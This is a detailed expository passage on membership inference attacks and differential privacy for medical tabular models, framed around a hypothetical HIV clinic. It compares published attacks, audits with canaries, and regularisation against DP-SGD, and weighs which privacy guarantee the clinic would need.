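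Bao and Bindschaedler warn that all four attacks were black-box and that stronger or white-box attacks might succeed. Their comparison also has no undefended network, so it doesn't show whether the attacks would have worked without noise. The clinic can avoid this problem by running the same attack on its undefended model first.

An attack result for one private model may not hold for another. Bao and Bindschaedler cite research in which models with the same formal guarantee leaked very different amounts depending on their training settings. The clinic should repeat the attack whenever it changes the learning rate or batch size.

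### The NIST genomics exercise

In 2025, NIST ran a red-team exercise in which participants attacked models they had not trained. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry that ranked first against the models with no noise and with ε = 200. The models used tabular data, with 125,767 gene variants per soybean plant, to predict which of four colours the seed coat would be. Each of the four members of a federation trained one network without noise, one at ε = 200 and one at ε = 10.

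The attacker acted as a dishonest server that could query every participant's model and had one participant as an accomplice. For each of 73 records, it had to name the participant who had trained on the record, or answer "none". Random guessing is right about 26% of the time.

De Carvalho Bertoli trained seven simple classifiers to guess membership from each model's predictions, then an eighth to combine their guesses with the record's loss. The labels for the seven were poor. In the one group he could check, about 43% of the records labelled as members were not members. He trained the eighth on the accomplice's records, whose membership he knew for certain.

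| | No noise | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attack: records assigned correctly | 53% | 38% | 25% |
| Best other entry: records assigned correctly | 30% | 29% | 27% |
| Combined attack: TPR at 1% FPR | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Simplified LiRA: TPR at 1% FPR | 92% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows come from a separate test on the accomplice's model alone, with 13 members and 103 non-members. The simplified LiRA trains no shadow models and compares a record's loss with the losses of known non-members. It did better than the combined attack on the unprotected model, but at ε = 200 it identified none of the members, while the combined attack still identified 4. An auditor using only the simplified LiRA would have concluded that ε = 200 was safe.

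The zeros at ε = 10 are weaker evidence of protection than they seem, because an attack that finds 20% of members on average would still miss all 13 about one time in twenty. The models may also have leaked little because they had learned little. In a simulation of the whole federation, accuracy on new plants was about 93% without noise, 80% to 85% at ε = 200 and 16% to 47% at ε = 10. Guessing gives 25%.

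De Carvalho Bertoli points out that training for 100 epochs on so few plants with so many columns encourages overfitting, which helps the attacker. The clinic's table has far fewer columns, so its undefended model would probably leak less.

### Leakage for one patient at a time

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk for each patient in seven medical datasets. They trained 200 models per dataset on random halves of the patients and, for each record, compared the scores from models trained with it and without it. Assuming bell curves, the attack AUC for that record is

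AUC = Φ((mean score with the record − mean score without it) / √(variance with + variance without))

This gives Φ(2.5/√2), or 0.96, for the unusual patient under undefended models, and 0.56 for the typical patient, whose averages were 0.2 apart. In a table with one unusual patient for every 99 typical ones, the average across patients is still 0.56.

The seven datasets include a hospital emergency department table with 418,007 records from 201,213 patients. The model used 64 features to predict whether a patient would be admitted, which is close to the clinic's task. On this table, as on the others, the attack did little better than guessing overall but was nearly perfect for a small group of patients. Some patients stayed highly exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

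Among the 1% of emergency records with the highest risk, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as in the whole table. Black patients appeared 31% more often and patients with cancer 18% more often. Knolle and colleagues attribute part of this to group size, because small groups tended to be over-represented among the most exposed records.

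Leakage may also affect records that were never in the table. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records shifts the model's predictions for that patient's later records, even when the patient's health has changed. An attacker might therefore be able to infer that a patient was in the training data from a newer blood test than the one the clinic trained on.

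#### What noise does for the most exposed patients

*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* applies the same per-record measure to the 1,014 patients in the Maternal Health Risk table. The attack drew 4,000 random halves of the table, with each patient in exactly 2,000 of them. It fitted each model to every half and recorded the model's confidence in each patient's true label. PrivTab's scores came from PrivTab itself, with its noise included, so the attack was fully adapted. At 13 milliseconds per fit, the 4,000 fits take under a minute, whereas private logistic regression would have needed about two weeks.

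| Model | Average patient's AUC | AUC exceeded by 5% of patients | Ceiling from the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL v2, undefended | 0.71 | 0.98 | none |
| TabPFN v3, undefended | 0.69 | 0.86 | none |
| PrivTab, μ = 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| PrivTab, μ = 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| PrivTab, μ = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Under TabICL, about 50 of the 1,014 patients had an attack AUC above 0.98. For the most exposed patient under either undefended model, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for attack accuracy approached 100%. For the most exposed patient under PrivTab, it was much closer to 50%. At μ = 0.05, the spread between patients was about what chance would produce.

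For these figures, the study multiplied every standard deviation by √2, because random halves of one fixed table vary less than samples from the wider population, which makes the "with" and "without" scores look more distinct than they would to an outsider. The same correction applies to the 64 overlapping models proposed earlier for the Diabetes table, where it would reduce the unusual patient's gap from 2.5 to 1.8 standard deviations and her TPR at a 1% FPR from 57% to 29%. The uncorrected 57% still applies to an insider who knows everyone in the pool.

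The correction suits a private model less well, because much of the variation in the model's scores comes from added noise, which does not depend on the pool. Removing the correction entirely would raise the figure at μ = 1.6 from 0.55 to 0.58, so the conclusion would hardly change.

#### Patients with several records

Knolle and colleagues also trained private models on heart recordings and mammograms. The risk fell as ε fell, but at ε = 1 some patients had an attack AUC above the guarantee's upper bound. They attribute this to the guarantee covering single records when many patients had contributed several. They conclude that protecting every patient fully requires calibrating the noise to the patient, not the record.

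Chance may explain some of these cases. With 100 models on each side, one record's AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, and Knolle and colleagues gave each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records. Even with no leakage at all, one or two of 20,000 records would reach 0.65, which is above the ceiling of about 0.58 at ε = 1. A clinic that finds a patient above the ceiling should retrain and measure that patient again before concluding that the guarantee failed.

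### Auditing the stated ε

An attack on real patients may fail because none of their records is unusual enough to detect. An audit instead attacks the most detectable record the auditor can invent, called a *canary*, and uses the attack's success to calculate a lower bound on ε. The standard method requires training the model many times.

1. The auditor invents a canary, for example a patient with extreme values in every column and a label that contradicts them.
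2. The auditor trains the private model many times, half of them with the canary in the table and half without.
3. The auditor computes an attack score for the canary on each model and answers "member" above a threshold fixed in advance.
4. The auditor replaces the measured TPR with the lower end of its confidence interval and the measured FPR with the upper end.
5. Because TPR is at most e^ε · FPR + δ, ε must be at least ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

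Suppose the clinic claims ε = 1 and trains 500 models with the canary and 500 without. The attack classifies the canary as a member for 100 models in the first group and 10 in the second, so the measured rates are 20% and 2%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the first rate is 16.6%, and the upper end for the second is 3.65%. Their ratio is 4.5, and ln 4.5 is 1.5, so the true ε is at least 1.5 with 95% confidence, which contradicts the clinic's claim and points to a bug.

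If the attack had flagged 25 models with the canary instead of 100, the measured ratio would be 2.5, close to the claimed limit of e¹ = 2.7. But the pessimistic rates would be 3.3% with the canary and 3.65% without it, so the audit would prove nothing. Even an attack that was right in all 1,000 runs could prove only that ε is at least 4.9 by this method. With 100 runs, that figure falls to 2.6.

An auditor who assumes that the procedure behaves like Gaussian noise can derive a much higher lower bound on ε from the same counts, but the bound is valid only if the assumption is right. Under this assumption, rates of 16.6% and 3.65% imply a μ of at least 0.82, which corresponds to ε = 3.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

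#### Choosing the threshold honestly

The auditor needs to fix the threshold in advance. Trying many thresholds on the same scores and reporting the largest ε gives a result that partly reflects luck and can exceed the true ε. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) found this mistake in published audits. For tight black-box audits, the best valid method gave a lower bound 74% smaller than the published one at a theoretical ε of 1, and 12% smaller at ε = 10. A published bound of 0.9 at ε = 1 would therefore fall to about 0.23. The clinic can avoid the mistake by choosing the threshold on half of its runs and counting errors on the other half.

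#### Audits with one or two training runs

A thousand training runs are practical for a small logistic regression but not for a large network. Bao and Bindschaedler describe newer audits that need only one or two. In the one-run version, the auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the table, trains once and then guesses the coin flips. If δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of correct guesses is at least 83.6%, and so ε is at least 1.6. If all 100 are right, the lower bound on ε rises to 3.5.

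*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves on this for auditors who can see the noisy gradients at every step. Its method relies on the test statistic built from those gradients approaching a bell curve, and its lower bounds are up to twice as large as those of earlier one-run methods. It also detected errors in DP-SGD code that earlier auditors had missed. In the clinic's case, 100 artificial rows among 400 patients would distort the model, so the clinic should audit a separate copy and never publish that copy.

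An audit can show that a claimed ε is false but cannot prove that it is true, because a better-designed canary might have revealed more. The test of PrivTab was about as thorough as testing can be. Its developers searched for the two neighbouring tables whose summaries differed most before noise was added, drew many noisy summaries from each, and compared them using the exact noise-free values. The error rates matched the intended guarantee at all six privacy levels. The developers also proved the sensitivity limit and the composition rule in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Neither the test nor the proofs cover what happens to the data before the noisy step, and even a careful clinic can lose its guarantee there.

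### Leaks that the noise does not cover

#### Scaling statistics and feature limits

Most software scales each column with averages or limits taken from the raw table and stores them with the model. In the Maternal Health Risk table, the lowest heart rate is 7, almost certainly a recording error. If the model file contains the limits 7 and 90, anyone who reads it knows that the table contains a patient with a recorded heart rate of 7. If only one row has that value, removing it would certainly change the file, which no finite ε allows.

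That is why the earlier PrivTab test with the real minimum and maximum was not fully private. Scaling can also happen inside a network. Batch normalisation, a common layer, rescales each record by the averages of its batch, so one patient's values affect the gradients of all the others. Clipping her gradient then no longer limits her total influence. The private models in the NIST exercise instead used a layer that scales each record by its own values alone.

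#### Tuning on the private table

Each trial run on the patients' data reveals something about them, even if the clinic discards the resulting model, because the results decide which model it publishes. Kuehne-Schlinkert's stated ε for Texas-100, for example, does not account for his search over six combinations of settings. Counting all six runs by ordinary composition multiplies μ by √6, which raises a stated ε of 1 to about 2.7.

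A researcher might fix the random seed to make results repeatable, or train ten times with different seeds and keep the best model. Bao and Bindschaedler point out that either practice breaks the privacy guarantee if the attacker knows or can reproduce the chosen seed, because the seed determines the noise.

#### Errors in the noise

Suppose the clinic promises protection when one record is replaced, but its code scales the noise to the clipping norm C when it should use 2C. The true μ is then 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the true ε is 3.4 instead of 1.6. The clinic can't detect this error from its test results, because too little noise makes a model more accurate.

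Such errors occur in published work. The PrivTab study cites a 2022 debugging study by Tramèr and colleagues, a 2025 attempt to reproduce PATE-GAN (a private generator of synthetic data), and a 2026 audit of differential privacy libraries. PrivTab's code has a related risk. By default it draws noise from an ordinary random number generator, and an attacker who could reconstruct the generator's state could subtract the noise. This default is fine for benchmarks, but the documentation tells users to supply a cryptographically secure generator for a private release.

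#### Explanations drawn from training records

A clinic might add a tool that gives *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a small change that would reverse a prediction. For example, the explanation might be that the model would not have predicted that a patient would need a bed if her white-cell count had been 340. A common method, NICE, finds the closest real training record with the opposite prediction and copies values from it, so the 340 may be another patient's actual count. Differential privacy's post-processing guarantee does not protect that other patient, because the tool reads the raw table again.

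Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, tested this with NICE on networks trained with DP-SGD. They used two tables, one with 14,980 brainwave readings and one with 20,000 sets of Wi-Fi signals used to locate a person indoors. The attacker trained shadow models, with and without access to the explanations.

| ε | Brainwaves: attack accuracy without explanations | With explanations | Wi-Fi: attack accuracy without explanations | With explanations |
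|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 43% | 37% | 48% |
| 3 | 27% | 79% | 44% | 70% |
| 5 | 38% | 74% | 61% | 74% |
| 10 | 57% | 68% | 65% | 70% |

The increases are large, but an accuracy of 26% is worse than a coin flip, which suggests that most of the tested records were members and that the attack labelled most of them non-members. On the brainwave data, precision stayed between 67% and 69% with and without explanations, so a flagged person was about as likely to be a member either way. The explanations seem mainly to have made the attack flag more people. Ezzeddine and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall but not false positive rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from better detection.

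Whatever these numbers are, an explanation that copies a real patient's values has no formal privacy guarantee, because no finite ε covers it. The clinic can keep the tool if the tool searches for explanations among invented patients, using only the private model's predictions. The explanations are then post-processing and use no further privacy budget.

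## Differential privacy compared with ordinary regularisation

The clinic could use *regularisation* instead of noise. Membership attacks work largely because a model fits its training rows better than new ones, and regularisation is a set of older, simpler techniques for preventing that. An L2 penalty discourages large weights. Dropout switches off random units of a network at each training step, so that no unit becomes tuned to a few patients. Early stopping ends training before the model starts to memorise. Label smoothing trains the model towards a probability such as 90% for the true label instead of 100%. These techniques often raise accuracy on new records, whereas noise usually lowers it. If they also stop the known attacks, noise adds only a formal guarantee, and researchers disagree about how valuable that guarantee is.

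### The comparison on Purchase-100

Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, trained the same type of network on Purchase-100 with each regularisation technique and with DP-SGD. They attacked every model with two simple methods, one using the loss and the other using how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes.

| Training | Test accuracy | Train-test gap (points) | Attack AUC | Advantage |
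|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.5% | 10.2 | 0.573 | 0.139 |
| Early stopping | 89.6% | 7.3 | 0.551 | 0.104 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.0005 | 89.3% | 5.6 | 0.533 | 0.073 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.001 | 88.4% | 4.3 | 0.522 | 0.049 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.005 | 76.2% | 1.6 | 0.509 | 0.017 |
| L2 (0.0005) and 25% dropout | 87.1% | 2.9 | 0.519 | 0.037 |
| L2 (0.0005) and 50% dropout | 84.5% | 2.1 | 0.514 | 0.025 |
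| Label smoothing | 88.5% | 10.6 | 0.594 | 0.164 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2.38 | 61.2% | 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.007 |

The L2 penalty of 0.001 removed 69% of the attack's AUC above chance and raised accuracy by almost one percentage point. Noise removed 95% of the AUC above chance, but accuracy fell by 26 points and training took three times as long. Label smoothing increased the leak, possibly because it leaves a recognisable pattern in the predictions for training rows. A technique that improves accuracy therefore doesn't always improve privacy.

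The undefended model is a fair baseline, since it is within three points of the best published accuracy. The attacks are a weaker part of the experiment. Against the models with L2 or dropout, their advantage was less than two points above the train-test gap, which an attacker can match just by checking whether the predicted label is correct. Unlike LiRA, neither attack uses shadow models to assess each record, and Khalil and colleagues left measuring the TPR at a low FPR for future work.

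The comparison also covered only one noise level. A model with less noise would have been more accurate and might still have stopped these two attacks. However, if δ is about 10⁻⁵ and the run behaves like a single Gaussian release, no attack on the noisy model can have an AUC above roughly 0.66, whereas the regularised models have no such limit.

### Earlier results on images and on Adult

Liu and colleagues made a similar case in 2021 with CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. They started from a network pretrained on public images and saved it after each of 15 passes through the data to compare stopping points. They tried noise multipliers from 0 to 0.05. DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of zero, which clips each record's gradient but adds no noise, gave the best combination of accuracy and privacy. For almost every noisy model, some noise-free model stopped earlier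 was at least as accurate and at least as hard to attack.

However, even the largest noise multiplier gave an ε of about 7,000, so the experiment compares regularisation with noise far too weak for any useful privacy guarantee. *Sharpness-aware minimisation*, which looks for weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss, did better still. On the easier ten-class version of the benchmark, it also beat DP-SGD at ε = 3.

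More worryingly, Liu and colleagues found that more members were exposed in all ten runs with DP-SGD than with sharpness-aware minimisation. But this count may be misleading if the same images were members in every run, as the description suggests. A loss threshold labels easy photographs "member" every time, so the members among them count as exposed even though the attack reveals nothing about their membership.

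Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022) compared differential privacy with ordinary regularisation on tabular data in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*. They trained a small network on the Adult dataset with dropout, with dropout and L2 regularisation, and with DP-SGD at nine noise levels.

| Training | Test accuracy | Highest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.4% | 0.131 |
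| 75% dropout | 84.5% | 0.085 |
| 25% dropout and L2 | 82.4% | 0.063 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 485 | 82.8% | 0.079 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 82.0% | 0.099 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 80.9% | 0.082 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 0.11 | 75.4% | 0.083 |

DP-SGD was less accurate than plain dropout at every ε. At the smallest ε, it was about as accurate as predicting an income under $50,000 for everyone, which is correct for roughly three quarters of the people in the Adult dataset.

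The privacy column is much less informative, because the advantage hardly changes between ε = 0.11 and ε = 485. If the run at ε = 0.11 is treated as a single Gaussian release, the advantage should be at most about 0.01, or 0.02 if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record, but the measured advantage is 0.083. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues reported the highest advantage over several attacks and several groups of records, which overstates the leak. We therefore can't tell from advantages between 0.06 and 0.10 which of these defences protects better.

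### The objection to large ε

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also object to how researchers use the term "differential privacy". In the highly cited papers they surveyed, ε was often 8 or more, and δ was close to 1/n or even larger, where n is the number of records. One paper on Adult set δ to 0.001, about 49/n, which would allow a procedure that publishes 49 people's rows on average. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue that such training amounts to ordinary noise addition, and that its protection has to be measured afterwards, as Jayaraman and Evans did.

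Part of this criticism is too harsh. The critics call ε = 8 meaningless because randomised response at that level gives the true answer 99.97% of the time. But Gaussian noise at the same stated ε has a μ of about 1.7, which limits attack accuracy to 80%. The critics also use the loose bound e^ε − 1 to dismiss every ε above 1. They are right about ε = 8, however, because an attacker could still find 27% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

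They also point out that the noise multiplier depends on the number of training steps, so a researcher who trains until the loss stops falling can't know the final ε in advance. Aiming for ε = 0.1 on an image benchmark, they first assumed 10 passes through the data, but training took 72 and ended at ε = 0.27. They needed six runs to reach the target, and the earlier runs also used privacy budget. Fixing the number of steps beforehand, as Abadi and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

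### How serious the attacks are

If membership inference attacks rarely work outside the laboratory, both defences may be unnecessary. Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as a real threat only if the model is not overfitted, the model's accuracy is within 5% of the best published result, the attack is reliable when only 10% of candidates are members, and the attack is computationally feasible. None of the 61 attack-dataset pairs they reviewed met all four conditions. Only 16 pairs were reliable, and only 12 of the 50 models whose accuracy they could check met the accuracy condition.

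An attacker who uses membership to learn a confidential value, such as a salary, can be certain of that value only if the table covers the whole population, because otherwise the matching row might belong to someone else. But if the table covers the whole population, everyone already knows who is in it, so the attack reveals nothing.

This argument doesn't apply to the clinic, where membership is itself the secret and nobody outside knows the list. The condition on computation doesn't help the clinic either, because Jebreel and colleagues rate any attack that trains two or more extra models as computationally demanding. That is reasonable for large image networks but not for a model trained on 400 rows.

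The attacks can also succeed on medical tables. In the review's own figures, LiRA found 33% of members on Texas-100 at a 0.1% false positive rate. If 10% of candidates are members, that gives a precision of 97%, although the review couldn't establish whether the attacked model was overfitted.

The review advises against defences that lower accuracy for tables that don't meet the conditions. For tables that do, it recommends training on a sample, replacing unusual values with synthetic ones, and regularising. The review shares authors with the 2022 paper and the Purchase-100 comparison, so the three don't independently confirm one another.

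### What average scores hide

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) support adding noise by criticising how researchers test other defences. They imagine a "defence" that publishes only whether one particular person was in the training data. It exposes that person completely and protects everyone else, so its average privacy scores in a test on thousands of records would be almost perfect.

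Real models have a milder form of the same problem. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class image benchmark, LiRA found about 4% of members at a 0.1% FPR across the whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues then used 20,000 trained models to measure this rate for each image separately, and it was 99.9% for the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, like a ship on land. In Khalil and colleagues' best regularised image model, the members that were still easy to identify were also mostly outliers.

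Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical, so Aerni and colleagues used 500 canaries made to resemble the most exposed images. They trained 64 models per defence, including each canary in the training data of a random half of them, and adapted the attack to each defence. If a defence had privacy settings, they chose the ones that gave the most privacy while keeping accuracy at 88% or higher. They then compared the defences with DP-SGD at similar accuracy.

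| Training | How it works | Test accuracy | Ordinary members found at 0.1% FPR | Canaries found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | L2 penalty and altered copies of images | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| SELENA | learns from models that never saw the record | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DFKD | learns from synthetic images labelled by another model | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| RelaxLoss | keeps the training loss above a floor | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
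| MoCo | learns image features without labels | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| HAMP | discourages confidence and randomises the reported probabilities | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | clipping and light noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 10⁸ | clipping and lighter noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for the highest accuracy | clipping and very light noise | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

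72% of DFKD's canaries were identifiable, although it looks like the safest of the rival defences on ordinary images. SELENA failed when the training data contained a near-copy of a mislabelled image, because the wrong label reached the final model through the copy. HAMP hides the model's confidence, so the attack instead checked which shifted and flipped versions of an image the model classified correctly. Khalil and colleagues propose a defence of the same type, which adjusts the outputs for outliers at query time and would need to survive this attack too.

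The test did not include dropout or early stopping on their own, so it doesn't directly refute the Purchase-100 comparison. But the undefended model already had an L2 penalty, and the attack still found every canary. An L2 penalty strong enough to close the average gap might do better, but it would have to be tested on the most exposed records.

The result is also closer to that of Liu and colleagues than it first appears. In both studies, the best form of DP-SGD had too little noise for a meaningful guarantee. Clipping probably explains much of the protection, because it limits the gradients of unusual records most. The two studies differ in what they measured, and an average over all images reveals little about a few outliers.

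Lightly noised training may not work as well on a small table as it did on images. The image models relied on techniques such as training on several altered copies of each picture, and there is no obvious way to alter a patient's row like this. On Adult, DP-SGD at ε = 485 was 1.7 points less accurate than dropout, with no measurable gain in privacy. In the NIST exercise on soybean genes, an attack still found 4 of 13 members at ε = 200. With ε this large, the clinic would have to judge privacy by the attacks it happened to try, just as it would with regularisation.

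### Guarantees against membership inference alone

A guarantee could also cover less than differential privacy does. Izzo and colleagues define *membership inference privacy* for a clinic that trains on a random half of its records. The training procedure satisfies the definition at level η if, for every record, no attacker can guess with an accuracy above 50% + η whether it was used for training. The attacker doesn't know which other records were used, and the accuracy is an average over all possible splits and outputs.

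Any procedure with an ε guarantee also limits the accuracy of a membership inference attack to 1/2 + η, where η = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) − 1/2. For example, ε = 0.41 gives an η of about 0.1, or an attack accuracy of at most about 60%. A procedure can meet the η limit without having the ε guarantee, so it sometimes needs less noise. Izzo and colleagues prove that the noise can depend on how much the output varies between random halves of the data, instead of on the largest change that one record could cause.

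The saving does not hold in every case. In the simplest version, the scale of the noise is (6.16/η)² times the standard deviation of the output across random halves of the data. Suppose the clinic publishes the average of a measurement between 0 and 1 for 200 of its 400 patients, and the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3. The average then varies by about 0.015 between halves. At η = 0.1, the formula gives a noise scale of 57, which would make the published average useless. Ordinary Laplace noise at ε = 0.41 achieves the same η with a scale of 0.012.

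The new formula is better only when a rare combination of records would produce an extreme output. Izzo and colleagues give the example of publishing one divided by the sum of the records, which becomes extremely large if the sum is near zero. They also report better accuracy than DP-SGD in a simulation with 500,000 records, but the DP-SGD result was worse than publishing all zeros. With that many records and only nine numbers to estimate, a single noisy average would have had a far smaller error, so the baseline was weak.

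A related definition, *Gaussian membership inference privacy*, describes the attacker's whole ROC curve by one number, μ, as Gaussian differential privacy does. It assumes the attacker doesn't know the other records in a batch, so those records act as part of the noise and training needs less added noise for the same μ. The experiments include both tabular and image data.

What the clinic would give up is considerable:

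- **Rare disasters.** Because η limits an average, a procedure that published each training patient's full file with a probability of 20% would satisfy η = 0.1. It would expose about 40 of the 200 patients.
- **The larger list.** The guarantee hides which half a patient was in. It doesn't hide that she was one of the 400, and all 400 have HIV.
- **Data.** The clinic would train on 200 patients instead of 400.
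- **Informed attackers.** A nurse who knows most of the training list is outside the definition.

The second point alone rules this option out for the clinic. The option makes more sense when membership of the wider pool isn't secret, for example when a hospital trains on a random half of all its patients and anyone could guess that a neighbour had been a patient there.

### Choosing between them

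The clinic can use regularisation and noise together. A stronger L2 penalty reduces the noise that a private logistic regression needs, and a smaller train-test gap leaves less membership information for the noise to mask. The clinic has to decide whether regularisation alone is enough.

With two classes and at least 10,000 rows, there is little reason to train without noise, because private models on such tables lost almost no AUC at μ = 0.4. With 100 classes and 10,000 rows, as in the Purchase-100 and Texas-100 experiments, noise lowers accuracy substantially. An L2 penalty with some dropout is then a reasonable choice if revealing membership is harmless, as it would be for customers of a supermarket that the whole town uses. The same applies to a table of a few hundred rows on a subject nobody minds being associated with.

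If membership is sensitive, whether ordinary regularisation is enough depends on who can query the model. When the only users are staff who can already open the patients' charts, they can learn little from a regularised model that they couldn't look up. Once the clinic publishes the model, it can't take back the copies, and anyone can attack them indefinitely, including with methods that don't exist yet. Testing can't cover future attacks, so the clinic needs a differential privacy guarantee with a small μ. If the loss of accuracy is too great with 400 patients, the clinic can pool records with other clinics or keep the model private.

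A partner hospital with a contract and a limited number of queries is an intermediate case. The clinic could give it access to a regularised model, or one trained with clipping and light noise, after running LiRA on every patient and checking the most exposed ones individually. Returning only labels would not be enough protection, as the attack on HAMP showed. If the partner also contributes rows or already knows most of the patients, it is close to the attacker that differential privacy assumes, and the clinic should treat the model as public.
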